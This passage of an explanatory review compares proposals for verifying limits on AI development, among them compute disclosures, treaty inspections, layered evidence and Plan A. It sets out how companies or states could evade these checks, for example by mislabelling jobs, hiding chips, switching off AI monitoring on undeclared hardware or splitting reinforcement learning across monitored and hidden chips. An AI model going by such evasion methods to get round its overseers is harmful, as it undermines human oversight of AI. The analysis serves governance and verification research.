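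2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100 hours, and sorts the jobs. "Capabilities R&D" covers any work that makes models more capable, even if the same work also makes them safer.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes some of the projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities, perhaps 30 of them, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used.
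4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In one example, a company spends 66% of its compute on capabilities R&D and 19% on serving customers. After it slows down, it spends 20% on capabilities R&D and 51% on serving customers.

The 30 descriptions work like spot checks on a training record. If the company has mislabelled 10% of the compute in that category, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 describes a mislabelled project, but someone still has to recognise from the description that the project is mislabelled.

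The expected cheater is a company, where executives might lie or staff might hide work from them. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies using outside computers and mislabelling capabilities research. They argue that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

If the 6% error is a share of a company's total compute, the audit could support a cap on research but couldn't rule out a single forbidden training run. A company that reports using 15% of its compute for capabilities R&D might really be using 21%, which is still far below the 66% in the example. But if the company has the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could do 10^25 operations in about five days at 40% of peak speed.

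In a shorter version with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in AI progress, by a year. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

### Rules between governments

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They expect any cheating to come from well-resourced states and work through three goals.

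The first goal is to locate the AI chips. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. The second is to show that known chips aren't doing a large training run. The owner keeps a register of what the chips do, and the verifier reruns part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The owner then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The third goal is to confirm that safety tests are genuine, which includes checking that the developer tested the model it actually uses.

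For the second goal, Scher and Thiergart also favor physical limits on data transfer, similar to the traffic caps described earlier. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast internal links but very slow links to everything else. If each group could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending the corrections from one training step of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code.

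Most of their other tools would need years of research first. But they point out that access can often replace technology. For example, if a chip can't securely report its location, an inspector can go and look at it.

Baker and colleagues consider a wider range of rules on models, data and code, as long as the activity takes thousands of AI chips and several months. They also assume a state that is determined to hide its violations. The verifier has to confirm that declared work follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work in either known or hidden data centres. For this they propose six layers of evidence:

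1. security features inside the chips;
2. network taps between the chips;
3. power meters and similar sensors, combined with replay of the declared work;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. The last three layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, while a state could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

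*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, analyses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. One of its schemes relies on the shared data centre mentioned earlier, which both sides would verify.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and four colleagues, makes verification part of a much larger plan called Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, all AI research becomes public, and companies in several countries scale up slowly together. The writers recommend this scenario but don't expect it to happen.

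Under Plan A, each side's auditors would work at the other's data centres, checking that the monitoring devices were in place and had not been tampered with. Other auditors in the chip factories would check that all new chips went to monitored sites. As a result, the United States could be confident of being able to audit at least 98.5% of China's chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The blog estimates that the technology could be ready in one to two years. Its author recently recommended grants to organisations building it, so the estimate is well informed but may be optimistic.

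### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Rule to verify | Expected cheater | Main anchors | What exists now | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute disclosures | A company's division of its compute | A company | Outside auditor, job log | Companies' own monitoring systems | About 6% error with stronger auditing |
| Three treaty goals | Chip locations, no large training runs, genuine safety tests | A well-resourced state | Inspectors, chip registers, trusted data centre | Inspection methods | Inspections at once, years for most other tools |
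| Six layers | Rules on models, data and code in large projects | A state hiding its violations | Chip maker, taps, sensors, trusted clusters, staff, spies | Staff-based methods, basic chip security, pilot taps | Substantial research needed for the three technical layers |
| Verified data centre | Several possible agreements | A rival state, under pessimistic assumptions | A data centre verified by both sides | A design | A few years, with serious effort |
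| Plan A | Limits on AI development in the United States, China and elsewhere | Either government, including secret projects | Auditors, taps, replay, factory inspectors | Pilot taps and replay on a rack of chips | One to two years for the devices |

The 6% figure applies to a company, the easiest opponent in the table. A company can mislead its auditor, but it can't build its own chip factory in secret or pass a law that forbids the auditor to speak. The same methods might not be as accurate against a state.

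The time estimates also cover different things. Plan A's figure covers the devices, but not installing them across two countries or training their guards. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of a guarantee processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips, but nobody has done so yet.

Finally, Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified limit on operations reduces risk only if the number of operations is a good measure of danger.

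### What is left when an anchor fails?

The next table removes one anchor from each proposal at a time and shows the main evidence that would remain.

| Proposal | No honest chip maker | No honest auditor or inspector | No trusted data centre | No reliable log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute disclosures | Most of the audit, with a less certain chip count | The company's own records, whistleblowers | Everything | Code, power bills, interviews |
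| Three treaty goals | Inspectors' counts, limits on data | Location signals, if the chips are secure | Inspections, limits on data | Inspections, limits on data |
| Six layers | Taps, sensors, staff, intelligence | Chip reports, whistleblowers, intelligence | Chip reports, staff, intelligence | Tap and sensor readings, staff, intelligence |
| Verified data centre | Records, but no safe machine to check them on | Records, but nobody to vouch for the data centre | Records that the verifier can't check in secret | Physical inspection |
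| Plan A | Taps and auditors, with a less certain chip count | Satellites, intelligence | Replay on the verifier's own machines | The verifier's copies of the tap hashes |

The compute disclosures depend most on the auditor. If the auditor is careless or corrupt, the disclosure is just another self-report. Dean and Larsen propose legal consequences for false figures. Companies would first include their disclosures in the safety framework they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later perhaps in their financial statements. A chief executive who has to sign the figures has a strong reason to have staff check them carefully. That helps against a project hidden from the executive, but not against an executive who is willing to lie.

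The company writes the job log, so it could label a training job as customer service from the start. A public log wouldn't expose the false label. The auditor would have to look at the code or interview the person who ran the job.

A dishonest chip maker would most undermine proposals that rely on chips to report on themselves. But even proposals that use taps and human inspectors depend on an accurate count of how many chips exist. If the factory has secretly produced an extra 50,000 chips, inspectors can visit every declared site without discovering them. Plan A would place auditors inside the factories for this reason.

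A physical limit on data transfer, such as a slow cable, slows training even if the log is false and no trusted data centre exists, as long as nobody has installed a second cable.

Plan A needs no shared data centre because the verifier can replay work on machines that only it trusts. Most rivals would find this unacceptable because those machines would have access to the prover's models and code. Public research leaves fewer secrets to steal, though companies would still have to protect their customers' data.

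### How independent are the six layers?

Baker and colleagues propose six layers that use very different kinds of evidence. They call the layers "largely independent", but several share an anchor.

The taps in the second layer and the sensors in the third would send their data to small clusters that both sides trust, and the clusters would compare the data with the declared work. If one side has corrupted those clusters, both layers may fail together. If the clusters use chips from the same designer as the data centre's, a flaw in those chips could affect the first layer as well. Buying from a different designer might not help much, because TSMC would probably have manufactured both designers' chips.

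Whistleblowing and interviews depend on the same employees, who live under the prover's laws. A government that threatens their families could silence them in both. Intelligence agencies are outside the prover's control, but they often learn about secret projects from the same people. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own government.

The first three layers also require the prover to let devices, inspectors or both into its buildings, so a prover that refuses access can weaken all three at once. Baker and colleagues suggest that the other side could treat such a refusal as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

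Suppose each layer has a 60% chance of missing a violation. If all six fail independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.6^6, or about 5%. If the taps and sensors always fail together, and so do the whistleblowers and interviews, only four independent chances to catch it remain. The chance of missing the violation is then 0.6^4, or about 13%. The system would still be strong, but well short of one with six independent layers.

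### Chips that nobody declared

Under any of the five proposals, a prover could pass every check at its declared sites and still do the forbidden work on chips it never declared.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that hidden compute affects nearly any rule for slowing AI development, including rules that don't mention compute. For example, a company required to monitor its AI systems for dangerous behaviour can switch the monitoring off on chips that the auditors don't know about. A company could also use hidden compute without a secret building, by having another company's public model do its research.

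Verifiers can't prove that no hidden chips exist, but they can estimate how many there might be. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory and not rely on finding secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and many small sites can now work together on one training run. The calculation is similar to nuclear accounting:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips at monitored sites − chips confirmed destroyed

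If factories have made 10 million chips and the records are accurate to within 1%, up to 100,000 chips could be missing without anyone noticing. The records are likely to be worst for older chips, which companies sold before anyone kept a register. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and location of compute among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. But a state that has been hiding chips for years would be much harder to verify than one that cooperates.

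Even Plan A's 98.5% leaves room for a large training run. If China has the equivalent of a million H100s, the remaining 1.5% is 15,000 chips, which could do 10^25 operations in about 19 days. If it has the equivalent of 10 million, the hidden share could do it in about two days. So meeting the target wouldn't be enough to enforce a ban on every run of that size.

The plan could still keep a secret project well behind. A run that would occupy a fifth of the country's chips for three months would take more than three years on the hidden 1.5%. The plan's target therefore works better when the forbidden runs are very large, and less well if better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous.

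The size of the hidden share is a guess. The most optimistic estimate in *AI 2040* is that only 0.1% of the world's compute might escape monitoring. *additional research for plan a* reports that many people on the team had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

Satellites and power data can help, mainly with large sites. Fifteen thousand H100s need about 15 megawatts, along with cooling equipment that may be visible from above. But a state could split them among three sites of 5,000 chips, each using about as much electricity as a factory. It could also generate the power on site. The AI Futures team considered a case in which China hides a project under a hydroelectric dam, and concluded that the project would probably fail. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers because the images are less reliable.

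People may be a better source. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them will is 87%. With only 20 people, it falls to 18%. A state hiding a project would therefore choose a few loyal people and let AI systems do as much work as possible. As those systems improve, whistleblowing is likely to become less dependable.

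Intelligence agencies can look for hidden chips without the prover's permission. But other countries can't easily check what an agency finds, and the agency may not want to reveal how it found out. A tip is more useful if the agreement lets inspectors visit the suspected site within days.

These methods work better together. Suppose the chip accounts have a 50% chance of exposing a hidden cluster, satellite and power data have a 20% chance, and people and spies have a 40% chance. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

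1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 76%

That would deter most states, as long as they expected someone to find the cluster before the training run finished.

### Inference first, or training as well?

In 2026 researchers also disagreed about what to verify first at the declared sites. Inference-only verification would show that monitored chips only run approved models, while training verification would check that training stayed within agreed limits. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI* that inference-only verification could support a worldwide pause in training, while training verification is arguably harder but would let some training continue. *AI 2040* recommends starting with inference and adding training later.

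The technical case for starting with inference is strong. The parties can keep a short list of approved models, and the verifier can rerun a sample of answers to confirm that an approved model produced them. Inference also needs much less data per task than training. A request with a million tokens takes up a few megabytes, while one training step on a trillion-parameter model starts from the parameters and the optimiser's running averages, which together take up 10 terabytes or more. A rack that can receive only small requests and has to give repeatable answers can do little training.

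There is also a political case for inference verification. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a summary by a self-described non-expert, points out that none of the technical tools is ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. With inference verification, the data centres could reopen and serve users, so a pause would cost much less and governments might be more willing to agree to one.

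AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests a similar order for American companies. As a stopgap, the government could require them to use all their compute on inference for outside customers. A later rule might reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that others can examine, leaving 5% for everything else.

Governments might be able to introduce some of the technical measures quickly. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the result of about a week's research, considers four:

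- unplugging the cables between racks;
- limiting bandwidth with simple devices;
- erasing clusters regularly to remove hidden checkpoints;
- recomputing a sample of outputs.

As far as its author knows, nobody has built a prototype that meets the necessary thresholds, so it is unclear whether governments could introduce inference verification quickly. Erasing memory is one difficulty. In an early test, a provable wipe of a single rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

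The main technical objection is that much of reinforcement learning looks like inference, because the model learns from answers it generated itself. A cheater could generate those answers on monitored chips and adjust the parameters on hidden ones. If generating answers takes 95% of the work, 15,000 hidden chips would be enough for a run that normally needs 300,000.

This scheme only works if the cheat keeps sending the adjusted parameters back to the monitored chips, so that the improved model can generate the next batch of answers. A trillion-parameter model would take more than a day to arrive at 10 megabytes a second, and it wouldn't match any model on the approved list. But a developer can sometimes adjust a model by adding a much smaller set of parameters, which would be easier to smuggle in. The verifier therefore has to limit and check the data going into each rack as well as the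 data coming out.

Lui warns against relying almost entirely on inference-only verification, though she doesn't consider it useless or propose going straight to training verification. If governments limit training instead of pausing it, tools that can only detect training won't help them much. The EU's 10^25 threshold, for example, applies to companies that are allowed to train.

Lifland also warns that if rules delay only large training runs, companies that continue their research will build up better algorithms that they haven't yet used. A rival could steal these algorithms during the delay, and AI progress might jump when training resumes. Preventing this requires a limit on research, so an auditor has to be able to tell research from customer service. Checking that every answer came from an approved model isn't enough, because a company can use an approved model to do research.

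Training verification faces more technical obstacles, including the open problems in the zero-knowledge scheme described earlier. Exact replay may be less burdensome than critics feared, since DeepSeek and Thinking Machines reportedly already use exactly repeatable software for training. Thinking Machines puts the overhead at 5%.

Governments might not have to wait for any of this. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. The article argues that they could probably use the companies' existing monitoring systems to verify detailed limits on training, including a ban on AI systems that do AI research on their own.

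This looks like the quickest way to verify limits on training at declared sites, but it relies almost entirely on people. The inspectors would have to understand the work well enough to notice a disguised project, and they would see the company's most valuable methods. A company racing a foreign rival would resist such access more than it would resist almost any verification device. The company would have less to lose if all AI research were already public, as in Plan A.

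For most other agreements, it makes sense to develop inference verification first, because it is closer to working and would make a pause less burdensome. But research on training verification has to continue in the meantime, since a successful pause will eventually raise the question of how to resume training safely.
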